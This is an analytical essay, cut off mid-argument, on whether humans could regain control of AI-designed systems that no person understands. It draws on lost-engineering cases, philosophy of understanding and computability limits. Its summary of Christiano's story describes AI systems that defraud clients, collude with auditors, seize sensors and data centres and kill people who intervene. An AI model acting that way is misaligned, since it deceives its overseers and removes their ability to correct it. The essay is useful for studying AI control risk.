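# Systems designed by AI that no human has understood

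## The argument and what "understanding" means in it

An AI-designed system is an artifact whose design an AI program found, such as a chip, a piece of software, a mathematical proof, a plan for an experiment, or a rule for running a power plant. Engineers have used computers in design for decades, but mostly to draw and check their own ideas. In the newer practice, a person states the performance they want and the program searches for a design that achieves it. Some of the results, including certain radio chips, work although nobody can explain why.

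This has led to an argument about human control. Suppose AI comes to design and run systems that people rely on, and people then lose control of them. To regain control, people would have to master systems they had never understood. They would have no earlier knowledge to relearn, so the loss might be permanent.

The argument is about understanding the design, not the AI that produced it. An engineer may know every line of a simple evolutionary search program (one that makes random changes to a design and keeps the improvements) and have no idea why the circuit it produced works. Conversely, nobody can follow the inner workings of a large language model in detail, but it can write a ten-line sorting routine that a student can check in a minute.

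Much of the worry about opaque AI is about the designer. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, start by claiming that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. Developers instead make current AI by repeatedly adjusting an initially random system towards the behaviour they want, so they do not know what mechanisms it uses. Such systems are more likely to have unwanted consequences, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. The same page lists the objection that drug developers also seem to work by trial and error with little grasp of mechanism. That objection applies equally to AI-made designs. Grace and her co-authors are concerned with how likely things are to go wrong, whereas the argument here is about whether people could recover afterwards.

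### Lost knowledge and knowledge nobody held

People do sometimes lose the ability to make things. The F-1 engine lifted the Saturn V moon rocket, which last flew in 1973. According to The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, the engine's manufacturer, Rocketdyne, left twenty volumes of technical records and several complete engines in storage, which engineers could take apart. It also left taped interviews in which the people who had designed and built the engines talked about awkward parts and the tricks they had learned. In 1992 the company counted 248 current staff with F-1 experience and 76 retirees who could help if asked. It estimated that restarting production would cost $315 million, compared with $1.77 billion for the original development (both in 1991 dollars), though the lower figure apparently left out the special test stands.

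Day's *A mighty thunderous silence* recounts that in January 2013 NASA engineers again fired an F-1's gas generator, which drives the pumps that feed the engine. NASA then dropped its studies of reviving the engine, so nobody has shown that those records and interviews were enough to build a complete new F-1, though they would have given anyone who tried a long head start.

Sometimes far fewer traces remain. Fogbank is a material used in American nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration closed the facility that made it and lost many of its experienced people to retirement, and government auditors found that it had kept few records of the process. The agency struggled to restart production. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it eventually solved the problems, and the new material is at least as good as the old.

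If nobody had understood an AI-designed system, people would have only the object itself and the files that specify it. They could not ask a retired engineer why a wire bends where it does, because no engineer ever knew. Even a complete archive of dimensions and test results might lack the design rationale, meaning the reasons why the system has this form and not another. Understanding the system for the first time would be research, and nobody could say beforehand how long it would take. Restarting a lost craft is different because it largely involves retrieving what people once knew, with some relearning where the records have gaps.

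The line between the two cases is a little blurred, since even good records leave things out. *Thunder in a bottle* compares a rocket to a house, whose plans do not explain how to hammer in a nail. If no living person knew how, somebody would have to work it out again. An AI-designed system may also contain many parts that engineers already know, but they would have no human account of how this combination does its job.

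### Four abilities

"Understanding" covers at least four abilities that matter here:

1. predicting what a system will do, including in conditions it has not yet met;
2. explaining why it works;
3. repairing or modifying it on purpose;
4. designing another like it.

Several philosophers also treat understanding as an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. The philosopher Alison Hills uses the term "cognitive control" for being able to draw further inferences from an explanation rather than merely accepting it on someone else's word. Kareem Khalifa doubts that these abilities go beyond those of ordinary scientific knowledge. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute, because controlling a system depends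 on having the abilities, whether or not they go beyond scientific knowledge.

Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil finds that people routinely believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't. So an engineer's statement that they understand a chip is weak evidence that they do. A correct prediction about the chip, or a repair that works, is much better evidence.

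A person can have some of the four abilities without the others, and someone who can ride a bicycle may have none of them. Almost everyone can ride one, Jones (1970) wrote in *The stability of the bicycle*, "yet apparently no one knows how they do it." In *The science of cycology*, Lawson tested people on how bicycles are put together. They made frequent and serious mistakes, such as running the chain around the front wheel, and even bicycle experts made some.

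Builders could design and mend bicycles long before anyone could explain how they worked. The first patents for a two-wheeled forerunner date from 1818. By the early twentieth century, according to Scientific American's *The Bicycle Problem That Nearly Broke Mathematics*, trial and error had produced something close to the modern machine, but very few people had asked why it worked. The puzzle is how a moving bicycle with no rider can steer itself out of a fall. One popular explanation was the gyroscopic effect of the spinning front wheel. Another was that the front wheel trails behind its steering axis, like the caster on a shopping trolley.

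*A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues, 2011) describes a bicycle built with neither effect. Extra discs spun backwards to cancel the gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis, which removed the caster effect. The paper models a bicycle as four rigid parts joined by three hinges, which gives two linked equations, one for leaning and one for steering. After a small knock, each component of the motion changes over time as $e^{\lambda t}$, and there are four values of $\lambda$. The bicycle rights itself if all four have negative real parts, because then every component dies away. According to the equations, the experimental bicycle meets this condition at speeds above 2.3 metres per second. When the researchers hit the coasting bicycle sideways, it recovered.

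The team had predicted the machine's behaviour successfully, but explaining it was harder. They could partly explain why it turns into a fall. The low mass at the front tends to fall faster than the higher mass of the frame, and that turns the steering. But they had found "no simple physical explanation" that matched the condition on the four values and would show why the machine turns by the right amount at the right moment. Whenever they tried a simple rule for what makes a bicycle stable, they found a design that obeyed the rule and fell over. A mathematician might reply that the equations are the explanation, and how much understanding we credit the team with depends partly on whether we agree.

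One of the team, Jim Papadopoulos, had worked out the equations at Cornell University years earlier. In 1973, he took a job with a frame builder in Liverpool, who asked him to leave because he was terrible at it. The story proves little by itself, because he had not yet done the mathematics, but knowing the equations probably would not have made him a better frame builder.

The abilities do help one another. Edge's *Learning By Thinking* argues that working out why something happened helps people predict and intervene later. Bicycle makers without a theory had stayed close to the shapes that felt right. Papadopoulos's collaborator Arend Schwab used the equations to identify a rear-steered recumbent bicycle that balances itself, a type that earlier builders had tried and found unrideable. Like those makers, a repair crew without an explanation may be competent only until it meets a fault that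 nobody has seen before.

### Understanding held by one person and by a group

The argument about AI depends on the claim that no group of people, pooling what its members know, has the abilities in question. The weaker claim that no individual has them is true of most large machines and would alarm no one. For example, no single person understood the whole of the Saturn V. According to The Space Review, different contractors built the first and second stages and did not share their documentation, and no complete set of technical documents ever existed. The people involved still built the rocket and flew it to the Moon.

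A group can also lose its understanding even if no member forgets anything. When the contracts end, the contractors leave, and the people who could have combined their knowledge no longer meet.

It is also unclear how well understanding passes from one mind to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills and others hold that understanding is a skill and that telling people things rarely gives them a skill. Others reply that understanding passes easily when the listener already has the right concepts. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holds that a person must grasp a correct explanation, not just have one. If the AI that produced a design can also describe it correctly, the description alone does not mean that any person understands the design. A group whose only knowledgeable member is the AI does not count as people who understand it either.

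### What retaking control would involve

Official definitions of lost control say little about getting it back. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI speaks of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". For a system that AI has been designing or running, such a path could consist of any of five acts:

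- Stop: switch the system off and keep it off.
- Restrict: limit what it can reach or do while it keeps running.
- Replace: put something else in its place that does the job well enough.
- Repair: find a fault and remove it without breaking the rest.
- Redesign: change what the system does, or how it does it, to suit a purpose that people have chosen.

These require different amounts of understanding. Imagine a program, written by AI, that balances supply and demand on a regional power grid. An operator who has never seen the code can cut it off. Restricting it requires some ability to predict what it will do when it reaches the limits. To replace it, engineers must know what the grid needs, but not how the old program met those needs, and a cruder controller from an earlier decade might be good enough. Repairing or redesigning it requires more understanding, because someone has to trace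 a fault to its cause or predict how changing one part will affect another.

Stopping a system is easy only if people can bear the consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. An operator who can stop the grid program but cannot replace it will not dare to stop it.

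What counts as success depends on how control is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, an ability that a person, a company or a whole research community can have. By this definition, what matters about the grid is whether people can still make sure that homes have electricity, whether or not they command the program. Control also comes in degrees and at different levels, so people can lose control of a component but keep control of the service. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if systems far below superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything) cause disruption.

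### The argument in four premises

1. People come to depend on AI-designed systems.
2. No person, and no group of people, understands those systems.
3. Retaking control of them requires that understanding.
4. People cannot build the understanding afterwards, or cannot build it in time.

Therefore, if people lose control of such systems, it stays lost, even if no AI is superintelligent.

The conclusion is conditional. The premises don't explain how people would lose control in the first place, and they don't require the AI to want anything or resist anyone. The argument therefore differs from a better-known one, which AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* also sets out in numbered steps. In that argument, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people hand most decisions over to it, it takes over others by manipulation, and humans lose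 control of the future. The two arguments partly overlap. The AI Impacts page quotes supporters including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that direct human control becomes increasingly difficult once machines do nearly all productive work, including the design of new machines.

Under premise 1, people can't simply switch everything off. In premise 4, "in time" can mean either before people can no longer manage without the service or before AI replaces the design they are studying with a new one.

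The argument's weak point is the word "understanding", which must mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Engineers might be unable to explain a chip but still able to predict its behaviour and replace it. If understanding means explanation, premise 2 is then true but premise 3 is false, because the engineers can retake control without explaining the chip. The argument succeeds only if people lack an ability that retaking control requires.

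Those who think that people could not retake control accept all four premises.

Those who think that people can build the understanding later deny premise 4. They can grant that nobody understands a given system today, and even that control requires understanding, because they think the ignorance is temporary. Some go further and say that people can avoid the ignorance altogether. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that there is no compelling reason why AI systems must be incomprehensible, and that the degree of human guidance over their development is a choice. The paper is about AI systems themselves, but if the same holds for what they design, people could avoid premise 2 by insisting on designs they can understand.

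People who think control does not require understanding reject premise 3 but can accept the rest of the argument. AI Impacts records the objection that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also accepts that people can keep control without approving every action. They can use limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures, provided that these still constrain the system when conditions change. Meeting that condition involves some of what premise 3 requires, because somebody must be able to predict that the limits will hold.

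## The view that control could not be retaken

Several writers have argued parts of the case that people could not retake control of AI-designed systems, but none claims that the loss of control would certainly be permanent.

### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use something that works before anyone knows why. He wrote in *Intellectual Debt* (2019) that people take on this debt when they accept a machine's answers "without independently trying to ascertain the theories that might animate them".

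People have long used things they couldn't explain, and doing so is often sensible. Zittrain (2022), in a book chapter also called *Intellectual Debt*, gives the example of aspirin, which dates from 1897 and which nobody could explain until 1995. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote, brings drug developers' trial and error to many other fields at once.

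One danger is that people who don't know why something works can't tell when it will stop working. In the late 2010s, MIT students altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. The same reasoning applies to systems designed by AI as well as to AI itself. To know roughly which loads would bring down a bridge, an engineer has to know why it stands, not only that it has stood so far.

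The debts compound when one unexplained system feeds another. Zittrain gives an example from 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen heard that the cheapest copy of an ordinary book about flies cost more than $1.7 million on Amazon. Eisen watched the prices for several days and found that one seller always charged 99.83% of the other's price, while the other always charged 127.059% of the first's. Together, the two rules raised the price by roughly 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268). At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million in 44 days. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had set prices by hand.

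Eisen worked out both sellers' pricing rules without seeing their programs, so people can sometimes understand a system from its behaviour alone. But each rule was a single multiplication. If both programs had weighed thousands of inputs in ways their owners couldn't explain, he would probably have learned only that the prices were absurd.

The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting groups of three or more. Zittrain makes this point about drugs with unknown mechanisms. Nobody can test all the combinations, so doctors discover many bad interactions after the drugs are on sale. Most pairs of AI-designed systems would never affect each other, and engineers could keep some of the others apart if they knew which pairs to separate.

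It may also be no one's job to find the missing explanations. Engineers use the term "technical debt" for the complexity that builds up when they patch a system in a hurry, and whoever runs the system is usually responsible for it. But intellectual debt can build up between systems with different owners. Zittrain also worries that academics, who are the most likely to supply the missing theory, won't be able to get the access they need. Companies hold much of the data and many of the tools, and they may be satisfied with answers that have no theory behind them.

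This gives some support to premise 4, that people won't build the understanding afterwards, or not in time. But Zittrain thinks people can still find many of the missing explanations. He proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers. Companies would deposit widely used data and algorithms where academics could study them, and researchers would start with the gaps that look most dangerous.

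Compounding could go further if AI designs its own successors. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Zittrain said that people might ask each generation of AI to refine the definition of "better" as well as meet it. After a few generations, the AI might be very different from the one they started with. He also said that anyone with a firm timetable for this struck him as "deluded or selling something".

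### The *Science* editorial

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. They warn that without sustained effort people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, 2026). The headline of Udinmwen's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* (2026) describes a "narrowing window" for understanding AI.

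The Chinese news report *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (刘, 2026) summarises their reasons. AI increasingly helps to design and improve other AI by searching spaces with so many dimensions that human intuition fails. AI systems also increasingly communicate with one another, perhaps in ways that depart from human language and reasoning, and they are learning about people faster than people are learning about them. Horvitz and West still think that people can keep AI understandable. They argue that watching how AI behaves is not enough, and that people must keep both the ability and the will to question, audit and guide it.

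The editorial is about AI systems. Applying its argument to the chips, programs and control rules that AI designs requires separate evidence, because an opaque AI can produce a simple design. The argument extends most easily to AI designed by other AI, which is opaque for the same reasons as its designer.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* explicitly distinguishes the inner workings of AI from outputs that people cannot comprehend. According to the paper, AI has already designed computer chips too complex for engineers to understand, which makes it highly plausible that AI will one day work with concepts beyond human comprehension. That inference is weak, because a chip may use only familiar physics and still have too many interacting parts for engineers to explain.

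### A world that people can no longer follow

A 2021 short story by the AI researcher Paul Christiano deals with both AI and what it builds. At the start, machine learning runs factories and warehouses, gives financial advice, and helps design robots and military drones, and people can still follow all of it. As change speeds up, they can no longer tell why one robot design is better than another, so they judge by results. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and the cities stay safe in war games.

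Some of the results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings it never had. People respond sensibly by adding sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising the systems for any fraud they discover. This works for a while, but AI builds and maintains more and more of the safeguards, and eventually people can't understand those either.

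At first, people still understand enough to shut everything down and leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. But any country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, so none does. Later, investigators who take a factory apart find masses of machinery they can't make sense of. They can trace a component along the supply chain without learning what it is for, and they have to ask another AI whether the factory makes household goods or weapons. Other programs warn of coming disasters, but people can't tell the true warnings from the false ones. Finally the AI systems, which now aim to ensure that nobody ever reports any trouble, take over the sensors and data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

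Christiano did not offer this story as a forecast. In it, society copes more competently than he expected, but making AI pursue what people intend is harder and the outcome is worse. People in the story can't regain control for two reasons. They don't understand the machinery, and by the end it is also using force against them, which would be a problem even if they did understand it. Their lack of understanding matters more in the middle of the story, when nobody is stopping them but they don't know what to fix.

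In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explains how people might fall so far behind. AI systems can be numerous and fast, and each can learn from far more data about its field than any person has seen. People who deploy AI in a new field now often have to understand that field quite well. AI may take over this work too, and people would then no longer learn about the field by doing it.

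One reader of the story objected that products would stay simple in outline. Modern technology is already very complicated, but someone understands each layer. A mining robot designed by AI might look like a cross between an animal and a fractal, but its owners would still have reports on how much it digs for what it costs. A car would still be a box with wheels and an engine. An AI rewarded for making good cars would have no reason to hide a machine gun in the steering wheel, since the gun would add weight and cost. The reader thought the AI was more likely to remove a piece of structure that no crash test required, and that people would then die in crashes they would have survived in a more cautiously designed car. Human designers make the same mistake, and a manufacturer using AI could add a new test and prototype another design within a week.

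Christiano replied that reports about outcomes were exactly the kind of understanding he feared people would be left with. Such reports are a poor guide to dangers that build up across a whole system. If people train AI to reduce near misses, they may turn them into catastrophes.

The reader's own example supports Christiano's view here. No test catches the missing piece of structure because nobody thought to test for it, and the manufacturer learns of it only when people die. That is tolerable when failures are visible and happen a few at a time, as car crashes do, but much less so when the first serious failure affects everything at once. The limits of weight and cost are also weaker outside physical products, because unnecessary code weighs nothing. The objection therefore works well for individual cars and mining robots, but less well for software or large networks of machines.

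Christiano also conceded that if people could follow a demonstration of the danger, they could train AI systems to explain such risks to them. The story therefore depends on plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch, which he counted among its more pessimistic assumptions. He thought the story would be much less frightening if the changes came slowly, because people would have time to solve the problems.

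### How long it would take to catch up

Some simple arithmetic shows why speed matters. Measure designs by how long they take to understand, so that people get through one year's worth each year, while AI produces $k$ years' worth. After $T$ years AI has produced $kT$ years' worth and people have understood $T$ of them. The backlog is

$$kT - T = (k-1)T \text{ years.}$$

If AI designs things ten times as fast as people can understand them, people will fall further behind until the design work stops. If it stops after five years, they will need another 45 years to catch up.

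Assuming a constant $k$ may be too optimistic. Suppose AI produces as much in the first year as people can understand in a year, and its output then doubles every year. After five years, people would need 26 years to understand the backlog, and after six, they would need 57. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) similarly argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that if AI's scientific output grows faster than people's capacity to absorb it, people will understand a shrinking share of the findings that have passed every check.

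However, people may not need to understand everything. If only a fraction $f$ of the designs matters for keeping control, and people study those first, the backlog falls to $(fk-1)T$. With the same figures as before, the backlog is five years if a fifth of the designs matter and zero if a tenth do. People can also skip designs that are no longer in use. If each design lasts two years before AI replaces it, people face about 18 years of work when AI stops designing.

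They would have to pick the right designs to study. Heidari and Mohseni suggest starting with scientific findings whose failure would be serious or hard to reverse and those on which many others depend, and the same rule would suit designs. It isn't always obvious in advance which designs those are. People designed every part of Boeing's 737 Max and still misjudged which part was critical. Boeing gave the aircraft more powerful engines, which tended to push the nose up, and then changed the software to push it back down. Zittrain describes this as a quick patch, one of a series of small changes that contributed to two fatal crashes.

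The calculation also assumes that people come to understand designs at a constant rate, but they could speed up. Once the design work stopped, engineers could move from supervising it to studying what it had produced, and nine times the capacity would cut 45 years to five. One good explanation may also cover a family of designs.

Engineers could also become slower. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned a new programming library with help from AI. The help didn't save them significant time, and afterwards they were worse at debugging and at understanding the concepts. If engineers lose such skills while AI is doing the designing, they will start on the backlog less skilled than they are now. Forty-five years is also longer than most careers, so those who began the work would have to train others to finish it. And if some designs are beyond human understanding, engineers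 will never finish the backlog.

Without that last possibility, the arithmetic implies that the loss would eventually end, perhaps in the distant future, so what matters is whether people can manage until then. A 45-year backlog in children's toys would hardly matter, but the same backlog in power grids might as well be permanent if people can't do without electricity while they study them.

### The objection that nobody ever understood everything

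Leonard Read argued in his 1958 essay *I, Pencil* that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because the work includes everything from felling trees to mining graphite. Nobody understands a whole economy either. People get along well anyway, so it may seem odd to worry about a few more things nobody understands.

Heidari and Mohseni consider the same objection in science, where few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. They reply that in the past, when one group of people stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to another, such as specialists, toolmakers or teachers. Other people could question those specialists and hold them responsible. By contrast, "AI can take over a task without any human holding the understanding it displaces." Earlier tools also left people to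 judge the results, whereas AI can take over the checking and criticism that would otherwise help people notice its mistakes.

This reply applies to the pencil as well as the Saturn V. A logger understands the logging and a chemist understands the paint, so if pencils start falling apart, somebody can find out why.

It deals less well with aspirin, because for almost a century not even specialists understood how the drug worked. But aspirin was one drug, and patients could stop taking it. Heidari and Mohseni would allow people to use such a treatment after successful trials, provided that it is labelled as not yet understood and researchers keep working on an explanation. They worry more about wholesale dependence. In the extreme, they argue, humanity's survival requires the capacity to "reconstruct, revise, or replace the systems on which humanity depends". That capacity doesn't require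 understanding every system, since people could replace some, such as the grid program, without understanding them.

The economy is the hardest case for this view. Economists, bankers and traders could pool everything they know and still fail to predict the next crash. Zittrain mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped more than a trillion dollars off American share indices for 36 minutes. People kept using the stock market afterwards, so they can evidently live with a system that no group of them understands.

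But people's control over the economy is loose. Governments can change taxes and interest rates but can't reliably prevent a recession. An economy keeps going through a crisis largely because people understand their own part of it. A baker whose mill closes knows what flour she needs and can look for another supplier. If AI designed and ran the bakery, the mill and the deliveries, there might be nobody with that local knowledge, and people trying to take over would have to acquire it in thousands of places at once.

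## The view that people can understand whatever machines design

The backlog arithmetic does not settle whether some designs are beyond human understanding altogether. If none are, people can always come to understand a design afterwards, and the only worry remaining from premise 4 is that they will be too slow. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, makes the boldest case that none are. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained.

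### Universal computers and universal explainers

Deutsch's idea comes from computing. A mechanical adding machine can add, but it cannot sort a list of names. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Engineers can build one from memory and a single type of electronic gate, called NAND, which outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. NAND gates can be combined to perform every other logical operation. A phone is slower than a supercomputer and has less memory, but with enough time and added memory it could carry out any computation the supercomputer can.

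Deutsch thinks that human thought is universal in a similar way. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and he thinks they could apply this method to any subject. According to a Fourmilab review of the book, his view is that people can in principle explain everything, either by persisting with the guesswork or by building the tools they need.

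Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues against the fear that AI could one day think as far above people as people think above insects. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (an AI able to think about any subject, as people can) could think. In his view, the only differences would be in speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

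Deutsch didn't consider the AI of 2019 to be thinking, because he reserves the word for processes that create explanations. By that standard, the evolutionary search program in the first section did not create an explanation of its circuit. People would have to come up with the first one themselves, which he believes they can do.

One reason to doubt that people can explain whatever they can compute is the time it takes. Suppose a chip performs a billion simple operations a second, and someone emulates it with pencil and paper at one operation a second. Reproducing one second of the chip's work would take almost 32 years without sleep. The person would then know what the chip does with one input, but might still have no idea why it is designed the way it is.

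Emulating something seems to be different from understanding it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* illustrates this with the Ackermann function, a short rule whose values grow extremely fast. He writes that with endless paper and time he could probably compute one of the larger values, but he wouldn't understand the result in the sense of fitting it into a picture of the world.

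Deutsch could answer that if understanding is itself a computation, a brain that can run any computation can also run the one that amounts to understanding the chip. But that computation has to fit inside the brain. The same discussion includes the objection that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that people can't wipe and reload their brains. A limit on memory then limits which theories a person can hold in mind.

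Notebooks and computers extend memory, and Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. Another participant replies that the pencil worked because Einstein could take the important results back into his head and reason further with them. Such aids therefore seem to help only if a theory comes in pieces small enough for a person to take in one at a time. I think the most serious doubt about applying Deutsch's argument to AI-made designs is that some of them may not come in such pieces.

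Someone also has to want to spend years studying a design. *Universal explainers*, the podcast DYEL's glossary entry on the idea, acknowledges that people differ in inclination as well as in speed and memory. Physicists have spent whole careers on the electron, but a company with ten thousand working controllers may not pay anyone to study one of them.

### Minds that lack the concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human minds probably have built-in limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't, such as what an electron is. Human minds are biological products too, so he sees no guarantee that they can solve every problem they can recognise.

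McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could never conceive of atoms, so it could never understand what physicists use atoms to explain, though it might notice that something needed explaining. McGinn thinks people are in the same position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He believes there is a natural explanation, but that people can't form the concepts it requires.

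This kind of closure probably doesn't apply to AI-designed chips. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), McGinn holds that people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which the elements interact. A chip is made of elements that interact by known laws, and engineers already have the concepts of metal, current and transistor. They fail to understand the chips because there are too many interactions to follow. Closure would be more plausible if AI began to design things with its own scientific concepts, but so far that is a prediction.

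Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn treats two different failures as one. People might be unable to find the true theory of something, or they might find it but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics, though many find it impossible to picture. McGinn's evidence is that the problem of consciousness bewilders us, which shows at most that the answer would be hard to grasp intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry don't claim to have proved that people can discover every true theory.

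The design file for an AI-made system lists every part, so engineers start with an accurate description, which physicists usually don't have. They may also be able to do without an intuitive grasp, as the bicycle researchers did. But a parts list is much less useful than the researchers' equations. Vlerick and Boudry themselves say that understanding requires a coherent web of representations, and someone would have to build that web from the list.

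### Extending the mind

Boudry and his co-authors describe how people have got past the limits of their unaided brains. Instruments turn X-rays and ultrasound into something people can see or hear. Writing stores more than anyone can remember, and mathematical models let climate scientists study a system that nobody could work through in their head. People also think together. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

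One argument for this view uses a thought experiment in which extraterrestrial anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have reported that humans had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, and so would never understand curved space-time. Human brains have hardly changed since then, yet physicists now teach the subject to students.

Metaphors help people build intuition. Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system, which worked because people were already used to the idea of planets orbiting the sun. Isaac Newton had explained those orbits by comparing a planet to a cannonball fired from a high mountain, so one metaphor can build on another. Each is wrong in some respects, and teachers replace the early ones as students advance. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, but an expert can often tell that a result is wrong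 before doing the full calculation. Engineers might develop a similar intuition for strange designs after working with them for years.

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery has to show that no combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would help. Nobody can show that, so their argument is a strong reply to the claim that people will *never* understand AI-made designs.

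The argument about control can rest on a weaker claim. Boudry and his co-authors expect that if human knowledge has a limit, reaching it will be like getting bogged down in a swamp rather than hitting a wall. Each further step will take more effort, but progress will never have to stop. They even allow that one day nobody may be able to grasp some theories. If people need the electricity back by winter, understanding the system too late could be as bad for them as never understanding it.

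### Processes too long to follow

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know everything about the process that bears on whether to trust its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing all of this impossible. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the computations are too fast and complex for any individual or group to reproduce or understand in practice. His worry applies to design programs too.

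The words "in practice" matter to him because he thinks philosophers too often ask what an idealised person could know, when the useful question is what actual people can know. A weather model that took a million years to run might be flawless in principle, but nobody could use it to forecast anything.

If a program tries ten million layouts before it selects one, nobody will follow the whole search, but the result may still be simple. An engineer can understand a bridge without having seen the architect's discarded drafts, though the drafts might explain some odd choices.

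Humphreys also says that the opaque step between the model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that computers now have to solve by brute calculation. Whether something is opaque may therefore depend on the mathematics people have at the time. But Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from the limits of the person studying them. If he is right, better tools and more colleagues may do little to reduce it.

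### Rice's theorem

Mathematicians have proved limits on what anyone can find out about programs. The best known comes from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that concerns what a program does, rather than how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

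As an example of how the proof works, suppose someone has a checker that always recognises when a program returns 0 for every input.

1. Choose any program $M$, together with an input for it.
2. Write a new program $N$ that ignores its own input, runs $M$ on the chosen input, throws away the result and then returns 0.
3. If $M$ eventually finishes, $N$ returns 0 for every input. If $M$ runs forever, $N$ never returns anything.
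4. So the checker's answer about $N$ tells us whether $M$ finishes.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. The checker therefore can't exist, and a similar construction rules out checkers for the other properties.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. It doesn't imply that nobody can understand AI-written programs, because engineers need to understand only the programs they have, and some of those, like the ten-line sorting routine, are easy to check. AI systems are programs too, so the theorem limits them just as much. If an AI can reliably tell that its own programs will behave well, it must be relying on a special property of those programs, and people might be able to learn what that property is.

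The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A real chip has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all, but there are too many to check in practice. A chip with just 300 bits of memory has $2^{300}$ states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, while the observable universe has an estimated $10^{80}$ atoms.

### Designs with no short description

Understanding a design often means finding a description of it that is shorter than a complete list of its parts. A counting argument shows that most possible designs have no such description.

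A flat grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or bare, resembles the pixelated structures in some AI-designed radio chips. An engineer can record any such grid in 400 bits, writing 1 for metal and 0 for bare. There are $2^{400}$ possible grids, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$.

Now choose any code for describing grids, however clever, in which each string of bits stands for at most one grid. To save more than 20 bits, a description must be shorter than 380 bits. The number of such strings is

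$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{379} = 2^{380} - 1.$$

The share of grids that the code can shorten by more than 20 bits is therefore less than

$$\frac{2^{380}}{2^{400}} = \frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

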